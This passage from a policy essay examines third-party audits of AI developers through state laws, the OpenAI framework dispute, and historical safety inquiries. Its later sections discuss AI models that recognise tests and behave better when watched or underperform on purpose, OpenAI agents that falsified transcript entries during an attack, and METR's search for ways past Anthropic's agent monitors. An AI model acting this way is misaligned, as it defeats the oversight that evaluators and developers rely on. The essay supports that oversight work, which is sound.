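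The Illinois auditor has stronger rights of access than most invited reviewers. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, but the developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The report must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain their methods.

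Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask to see the report, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. The act doesn't clearly give anyone outside the company and its auditor the right to compare the full and public versions. Members of Congress could do so with the 1990 warhead report.

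A developer does not have to delay a release or fix anything after a bad report. If the company has broken its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The company might lose more money from customers or investors leaving than from fines, but only if the published version of the report shows how bad it was.

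The act also protects employees who work on serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. This list of recipients does not include the auditor, so an employee in Tomek Korbak's position at OpenAI could not rely on this section when talking to one. Adding auditors to the list would be a small change, and it would help them find out what is missing from the company's documents.

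### California's register of auditors

California has instead set standards for the auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) describes as the nation's first such standards. One, Senate Bill 813, sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, according to CIO Dive.

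The other bill, AB 1405, requires a state agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, no one may legally sell or conduct the audits the bill covers without registering. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must give the client a signed statement that they followed the law's requirements, and must avoid interests or relationships that would impair their independence. Anyone can report misconduct. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration, and the agency can refer cases to the attorney general.

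AB 1405 addresses one gap in the Illinois act, which has no penalty for a bad auditor. But it regulates people who sell audits, so the client presumably still chooses and pays the auditor. A register can exclude the worst auditors and still leave clients free to pick the most lenient of the rest.

The legislature also weakened one of the bill's protections. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The digest of the final version mentions a ban on seeking or accepting such a job only while the auditor is taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join an AI company next year has a reason to be lenient with it now, even if nobody has discussed a job. Brundage and colleagues recommended waiting periods both for auditors joining companies and for company staff becoming auditors.

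### Voluntary rules in Europe and Washington

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for developers of the most capable models to appoint qualified independent evaluators. A developer can skip this if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

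The exception for developers that search for an evaluator and don't find one is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the rule, because the developer runs the search and offers the terms. An evaluator that turns down an assignment with poor access may make it easier for the developer to proceed without an evaluator. The developer reports to the EU's AI Office, so the office can see more than the public does.

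The American federal government has relied on a voluntary accord, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that ignored a bad report would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

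### Who decides what a company promised

The Illinois act and California's transparency law require large developers to follow their own published frameworks. A dispute about OpenAI in February 2026 showed that someone also has to interpret those frameworks.

On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking those rules, and therefore California's law. It argued that the rules required safeguards against a model with this rating acting contrary to OpenAI's intentions, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

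OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only for a model that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without help. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, so it denied having broken its commitment.

More tests could have shown how autonomous the model was, but not whether autonomy mattered under the framework. The dispute was partly about a definition, like the 1990 disagreement over whether American warheads were "safe". OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and judged whether the model met the condition. California's attorney general could have challenged OpenAI in court, but the company could act on its own reading until a judge decided otherwise.

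An auditor appointed under the Illinois rules would not have solved this. The auditor would have had to adopt one reading before saying whether OpenAI had complied, and OpenAI could have chosen an auditor who shared its reading. Choosing an auditor this way is harder to detect than the auditor shopping in Gujarat, because nobody has to falsify anything and repeating the auditor's measurements would not reveal it.

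It would help if auditors had to report every reasonable reading of a disputed rule and say whether the company complied under each. A regulator could also give binding interpretations before a release. Or it could read ambiguous terms against the company that drafted them, as courts often do with contracts. That would give companies a strong reason to write clearly, but it might also encourage them to promise less, since current laws let developers decide much of what their frameworks contain.

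### Four levels of assurance

Even an independent auditor may have to take much of a company's evidence on trust. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much an audit depends on that trust.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly covers the properties of a particular system | Starting point for all leading AI systems |
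| AAL-2 | Sees more secret information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines risks across the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception by the company large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

They described AAL-1 as the best current practice in January 2026. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report was probably near that level, since METR relied on Anthropic to recheck its own answer about training. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's embedded team the highest of its three tiers of access, which comes closer to AAL-2.

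An auditor at AAL-2 can interview staff and compare documents, which may expose a lie. Ruling out a lie, as AAL-4 requires, is much harder, because the auditor must also know that the records are complete and that the company has not hidden a model or a computer cluster. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not be sure of this, because all their records came from OpenAI.

A label like this would help readers who can't see the evidence. A favourable verdict at AAL-1 means roughly that the company's argument holds if its facts are right. A company could not honestly present such a verdict as proof that nobody misled the auditor.

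The levels do not measure the auditor's incentives, which Brundage and colleagues treat separately. An auditor could have all the access AAL-2 requires and still depend on the company for next year's work. A reader would therefore need to know who chose and paid the auditor, as well as the level.

The levels also give little indication of how long a verdict remains valid. Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and wanted the findings to lapse automatically once those conditions change. They also proposed further reviews after major releases and serious incidents, with automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest. The Illinois act requires only one audit a year, so a developer could release several models between reports.

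### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues called for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. One option is donations, which fund METR. Donors don't usually sell AI models, so they have less reason to want a favourable verdict, but they may have strong views about AI and can withdraw their money. The company can also still refuse entry to an auditor funded by donations.

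Alternatively, the people who would lose money from a false verdict could pay the reviewer. Credit ratings provide some evidence for this. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, which compared a rating agency paid by the companies that issue debt with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

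For AI, an insurer could pay the auditor and base the price of its policy on the findings. It would want accurate findings because it would have to pay for some of the damage, but it would care mainly about the losses it had agreed to cover. A catastrophe might cost far more than the policy's limit or bankrupt the insurer, so the insurer's concern would not be proportional to the harm. Many insurers are still deciding whether to cover AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude those risks.

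A levy on developers is closest to what Gujarat did. Every large developer would pay into a fund, and a public body would use it to hire and assign auditors. The Illinois act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it, and the legislature could add the auditors' fees to that cost. The auditors would then work for the state, though the developers would still provide the money.

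The levy would not achieve much by itself, because auditors would still compete to please developers if developers kept the right to choose them. The public body could also become too close to the companies or choose auditors for political reasons. A random draw from a list of qualified organisations would limit both risks.

Somebody also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues proposed that companies, donors, investors and insurers fund independent studies of audit quality and publish the results. They also proposed an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke the accreditation of auditors that did poor work. Such a body could also have settled what OpenAI's framework meant, if legislators had given it that power.

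### Cost, leaks and the shortage of reviewers

Cost is a weak objection for the companies these laws cover. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. At an assumed $10,000 per person-week, that would be $280,000, or less than 0.06% of the revenue threshold for the Illinois audit rule. Staff time and delays would add to this, and a full audit would take far more than 28 person-weeks, but even an audit ten times as expensive would cost the smallest of these companies about half a percent of its revenue. The objection would be much stronger if legislators extended the rules to small firms.

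Leaks are a more serious problem, and random assignment makes them worse. A company that chooses its reviewer can pick one it trusts, while a random draw might assign it one that has just examined its main competitor. More organisations would also see each company's secrets over time. A developer could reasonably be allowed to reject an auditor for a documented conflict of interest, as long as somebody else judged whether the conflict was real.

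Brundage and colleagues suggested showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on the company's premises, or letting an AI system analyse it and report the result. Both would reduce leaks but make the audit somewhat less reliable. If only one auditor sees a document, no colleague can correct a misreading. AI readers also make mistakes, as the Hugging Face investigators found.

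The shortage of reviewers is harder to fix, and it affects almost every other proposal. If only four organisations are qualified and a developer can reject two of them, the draw isn't very random. Experts also move between AI companies and the groups that assess them, so a strict waiting period would exclude some of the people best able to do the work. But a waiting period is also more important when the pool is small, because an auditor is more likely to be judging a future employer.

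Auditing organisations could share staff or hire specialists for particular questions, as Brundage and colleagues recommended. Accounting firms might also enter the market. The Illinois act requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, and a large accounting firm could gain that experience by hiring a few. Such firms know how to test records and internal controls, but they would depend heavily on those few people to judge whether a safety test was any good.

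An audit could become box-ticking, where the auditor confirms that a company followed its procedures without asking whether they work. The Illinois act risks this because it calls for an audit of compliance, mostly with a framework that the developer wrote. A company could pass every year with a weak framework, or fail for missing a single step in a demanding one. Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to set their own tests and criteria, and to compare a company with the best practice in its industry as well as with its own promises.

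Box-ticking can also begin with the people who receive the reports. Gujarat's pollution board did not trust the audits, so its review of them had become mostly a formality. Industry groups then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board was not following them up, but the court refused.

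## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the five historical reviews with the three reviews of AI developers. The Nimrod row lists two reviewers, QinetiQ before the fire and Haddon-Cave after it.

| Case | Who appointed the reviewers? | What did they see? | Own tests? | Heard staff privately? | What did they publish? | Dissent on record? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
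| Committee on Designs, 1871 | The Admiralty | Designs, evidence from constructors and officers | Could check calculations | Out of public view | Report after seven months, then 363 pages of evidence | Two admirals, in a separate paper | Higher sides for *Devastation*, new design for *Fury* |
| *Challenger*, 1986 | The President | Records of NASA and Thiokol, witnesses | Feynman polled engineers in writing | Partly, in closed sessions | Report and hearings | Feynman's appendix | An outside audit of NASA's risk assessments |
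| Nuclear warheads, 1987–90 | Congress, though Livermore added its own authors in 1987 | Secret records | No | Not known | Public versions of secret reports | Kidder against his own laboratory | Little that the reviews clearly caused |
| USS *Iowa*, 1989–91 | Congress, through GAO | Powder, turrets, some of the residue | Yes, hundreds | Not known | Full technical report | None | New loading rules, and the Navy withdrew its accusation |
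| Nimrod, 2004 and 2007–09 | The Ministry of Defence, both times | QinetiQ: presentations. Haddon-Cave: the full record | No | Haddon-Cave interviewed hundreds | Haddon-Cave's report | None | A new air safety authority |
| Anthropic's risk reports, 2025–26 | Anthropic | Unredacted reports, written answers | No | One employee in 2025 | METR's reviews | METR's objections to Anthropic | Anthropic corrected its text |
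| METR inside Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | Internal data, but not the unreleased models | Own analysis, no experiments on those models | About 15 interviews, some subjects excluded | Conclusions without most of the best evidence | Team disclosed that it disagreed | Too early to tell |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | OpenAI, after METR proposed it | About 1,200 transcripts and the agents' messages | No, OpenAI had deactivated the model | Spoke with nine researchers | Report with some removals | None | A corrected account of the attack's size and motive |

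The column on private conversations is the least certain, because published accounts often record an interview but not whether a manager was present.

Knowing who appointed a reviewer is not enough to predict how good the review will be. QinetiQ and Haddon-Cave both worked for the Ministry of Defence, but QinetiQ approved reports it had not read, while Haddon-Cave spent 20 months examining the record. The appointing body seems to matter more when reviewers need something the organisation would rather not provide. Sandia had a senator's support when it asked the Navy for full-size drop tests, while METR had only its agreement with Anthropic.

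USS *Iowa* is the only case in which the reviewers did extensive physical tests, and the only one in which an organisation publicly withdrew its main finding. With only one such case, the link could be chance, but the Navy would have found a failed test much harder to dismiss than a critical opinion.

### A procedure for conflicting testimony

The cases suggest six steps for a reviewer who hears incompatible accounts. Each step has at least one case that supports it and at least one that shows its limits.

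1. Fix the exact claim and define its terms. In 1990 officials and laboratory directors disagreed about whether American warheads were "safe" partly because they meant different things by the word. Surveys have the same problem. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a survey of how much AI tools had changed people's work. The median answer was three times for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times for the value of the work. Two honest witnesses could quote these figures against each other without disagreeing about anything. But precision is not enough. HMS *Captain*'s constructors had calculated to within half a degree the angle at which she would capsize, and they still thought she was safe.

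2. Collect records made before the dispute. The Rogers Commission used NASA's flight readiness papers to check what Lawrence Mulloy said they contained, and BAE's own hazard list showed that it had left the Nimrod's hot duct unassessed. People who write before an accident don't yet know which version of events will suit them. However, their records can be sincere and wrong, like the admirals' praise of *Captain* after a gale. Records can also be false. OpenAI's agents had falsified some entries in the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. A reviewer should therefore compare records that different people or systems kept.

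3. Question people separately, before they hear one another's answers. Feynman's slips of paper revealed a disagreement about the shuttle's engines that a joint briefing had hidden. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, voted on their own productivity where colleagues could see. METR had other reasons to discount those polls, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees had put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. Separate questioning would have fixed neither problem. The *Iowa* investigation is a warning about interviews in general, since a shipmate accused Clayton Hartwig under interrogation and soon withdrew the statement.

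4. Work out what each account predicts, and look for a place where the predictions differ. If a chemical device had left the steel wool in *Iowa*'s gun, there should have been none in the grooves that a copper fin had sealed off from the explosion. Sandia found some there. The shuttle's 24 safe flights were much less useful, because they were likely on either estimate of the risk. In the warhead dispute of 1987 this step would not have helped much. The laboratory's best argument was that its experts would lose their skill without nuclear tests, and nobody could check that for years. A reviewer in this position has to admit that the evidence cannot yet decide between the accounts.

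5. Run the test on which the accounts differ. The Navy said that no accident could have ignited *Iowa*'s powder, and the eighteenth full-size drop refuted it. *Captain* had plenty of testing too, but in winds where a safe ship and a dangerous one behaved alike. When the constructors finally did the right test, nobody gave her captain the result. A decisive test may also be unavailable. METR could not experiment on Anthropic's unreleased models, and the warhead reviewers could not order nuclear explosions.

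6. Record what remains unresolved, who disagrees and what evidence would settle it. The Admiralty printed the dissent of Admirals Elliot and Ryder, and readers could weigh it against Elliot's known dislike of such ships. METR disclosed that its team disagreed about Anthropic, as NDTV reported, though a minority's own estimate would be more useful to readers than the news that a minority exists. The danger is that reviewers will call a question unresolved to avoid an awkward finding. *Captain*'s court-martial arguably did this when it declined to choose between Nathaniel Barnaby's account and Edward Reed's.

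The steps need not always come in this order, and a reviewer who can run the decisive test on the first day should do so. Sandia could answer its main question by testing the powder, so it had little need to judge anyone's honesty. METR could not test the models, so it had to rely more on interviews at Anthropic.

### The people are similar

Most of this procedure concerns people and documents, and AI companies resemble older organisations in both respects. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that reviewers need expertise, which "probably" means their careers have crossed with those of the people they review. The physicists who reviewed American warheads had the same problem. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company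 staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff.

Commercial ties between reviewers and the organizations they review are also familiar from earlier cases. According to NPR, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators, although Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses. Neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators, and that evaluators must decide which terms they can accept with dignity.

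The analogy is weaker for the machines themselves, so the step that carries over worst is testing.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a ship, an AI model may behave better if it thinks someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models classified 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 of which came from tests. Their answers were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones.

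This shows what models can do when asked, but not that they consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or act differently when they suspect it. Research on whether they act differently is divided. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to say that it was in a test. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

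Reviewers can't rely on searching for mentions of a test to determine whether a model knew it was being tested. Models in the specification gaming study mentioned one extremely rarely, but the study reports that rate only as a lower bound on how often they knew. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model in its study distinguished tests from real use somewhere in its internal activity, though this distinction may not appear in what the model writes.

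Suppose that a model would misbehave in 1% of real situations of some kind, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Reviewers would then see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of their tests. In 300 tests, they would have a 55% chance of seeing none, compared with 5% if the model never recognised a test.

One outside evaluator has declined to assess a model's alignment (whether its aims match those its developers intended) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. This refusal was probably more useful to readers than a pass, since a model that hid its behaviour would also have passed.

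Evaluators disagree about how serious the problem is. In a statement quoted by NPR, Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" how models behave when they think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to further any long-term goal. Selsam was describing a trend, so both could be right.

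### Results that do not carry over to real use

Even if a model behaves the same way in a test as outside it, the test may involve the wrong kind of work. Mallen said it was very difficult to make sure that results "actually tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, AI agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore succeeded half the time only on tasks of roughly three hours or less. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. He blames this partly on the choice of tasks, since benchmarks usually need ones that a computer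 can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a benchmark result as a forecast of performance at work. It is weaker evidence of how large the gap is, because OpenAI estimated its own success rates and its tasks differ from those in METR's tests. Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run its finished models.

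METR has tried to make its tests more realistic. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evidence on public models that November and warned that these abilities were getting harder to measure. The update included longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast applies to well-specified tasks, and these results are a reason not to extend it to all research.

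Older reviewers had similar trouble. *Captain*'s cruises did not predict how she would behave in a squall, and Sandia could not be sure that small drop tests would apply to a full-size gun. But it matters which way a test is wrong. The cruises made a dangerous ship look safe. A benchmark that exaggerates a model's abilities makes it look more dangerous than it is, which is the less harmful error if the question is whether to release it. If a model recognises a test and behaves well, or deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills, the test makes it look safer than it is, as the cruises did with *Captain*.

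### A different machine every few weeks

The Committee on Designs judged a ship that stayed in the fleet for more than three decades. The Nimrod changed more, but about 20 years passed before it had both its second hot duct and its permanent refuelling equipment. Anthropic finished training new models while METR was still examining the company.

This affected METR's main result. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, compared with METR's 1.9. According to Infobae, METR explained that it had included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The two numbers therefore describe different sets of models and do not necessarily conflict.

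Rapid releases also leave less time for review. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before release, according to NPR. SecureBio, which had already reduced the scope of its assessment, got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

A developer can partly address this by stating in advance which later models its argument covers. According to METR's review, Anthropic did this in 2025, when it argued that its conclusion about sabotage also applied to future models within a specified scope. A navy does something similar when it approves a class of ships rather than each ship. But two ships built from the same drawings will have nearly the same stability, while a new model trained with slightly different methods may behave differently in ways nobody planned,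 so someone outside the company has to check whether each new model falls within the scope.

### No stability curve for AI

An Admiralty constructor needed only the hull drawings and one inclining test in calm water to calculate how strongly *Captain* would resist capsizing at angles the ship had never reached. Nobody can yet measure an AI model in ordinary conditions and calculate from the results how it would behave in extreme ones.

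Researchers are also still correcting the instruments used to test AI models, whereas a foot-ton of righting moment means the same thing on every ship. Li and colleagues found that questions which revealed one model's ability to recognise tests could work little better than chance on another. The ratings also depended on which model had produced the real sessions, which accounted for about 11% of the variation in one experiment and could change the order in which models ranked.

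AI reviewers need agreed rules as well as better science. The constructors of 1870 had *Captain*'s stability curve before it sank, but they had no agreed rule for how much stability was enough, so they deferred to officers who liked the ship. AI reviewers lack both a comparable measurement and a rule for judging it. Governments could set some rules without waiting for the science, such as requiring a company to monitor a minimum share of the work its AI agents do internally. When METR and Redwood estimated the monitored share at OpenAI, there was no agreed standard for judging whether it was acceptable.

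AEF-1 covers the conditions of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest, but not how safe a model should be, so it does not fill this gap. It could still make reviews easier to compare. If every evaluator disclosed how many days it had for its assessment, readers would know that a four-day review was unusually short.

### What shipwreck inquiries lacked

Defenders of AI reviews have a good reply to much of this, because AI developers can preserve evidence better. Most of the evidence sank with *Captain*, and most of the wreckage of Nimrod XV230 disappeared. An AI developer can log everything a model wrote and did, store an exact copy of the model, and put that copy back into the same situation as often as reviewers want.

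Repeated tests can reveal rare failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, reviewers need about 3,000 runs. That many full-size drop tests, with fresh powder each time, would have needed about 700 tons of propellant, but a computer can repeat a short conversation 3,000 times cheaply. Repeating tasks that take an agent days would cost far more.

Reviewers can also change one detail at a time. For example, they could take the record of an agent that broke a rule, remove whatever suggested that it was in a test, and see whether the agent breaks the rule again. If they have access to a model's internal activity, they can alter that too, which nobody could have done with a witness from Thiokol. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when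 it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

Some reviewers already run tests inside companies. METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 project in which METR looked for ways to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents.

But reviewers have these advantages only if the company grants them. By the time investigators arrived at OpenAI, the company had deactivated the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A model's surroundings are also harder to copy than the model. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, so a faithful rerun would have to recreate all of them, along with the computers they could reach. Companies could agree with reviewers in advance to preserve both the model and its surroundings after any serious incident.

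### Eight chosen cases

These eight cases cannot show how often confidential reviews succeed. Five of them followed a disaster or a serious incident, if one counts the Committee on Designs, which the Admiralty appointed after *Captain* sank. Disasters lead to inquiries, and inquiries expose earlier reviewers who missed the problem. Few people would have heard of QinetiQ's work on the Nimrod if XV230 had not caught fire.

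Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 safety claims, of which 100 are false. They reject 90 of the false claims and approve the other ten, four of which lead to disasters. Someone who studies only disasters will find four cases, all approved by the reviewers. The reviewers will look useless, although they caught 90% of the false claims.

Published reviews of AI companies may be biased in the opposite direction. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. The companies could not veto the report itself, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But if companies with bad results are more likely to withdraw, published reviews will make the industry look safer than it is.

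The sample is narrow in other ways too. METR took part in all three AI cases, so we cannot separate the effects of independent review from the effects of METR's own habits. All five historical cases come from Britain or the United States. Even eight cases drawn at random would give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If four had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 16% to 84%.

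A single case can still refute a general claim. The Nimrod case shows that an independent adviser's approval can be worthless, and the *Iowa* case shows that experts who think they have ruled out every accident can be wrong. The cases are weaker support for the six-step procedure, because it comes from them. A fairer test would give several groups of reviewers the file on an old dispute, with the outcome removed, and ask only some of the groups to follow the procedure.

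Estimating a success rate would require a list of reviews compiled before the results were known, and a second measurement of what each review assessed, like the one in the Gujarat experiment. AI companies and their reviewers could start such a list by publicly registering each review when they sign the contract, so that a company could no longer withdraw unnoticed.
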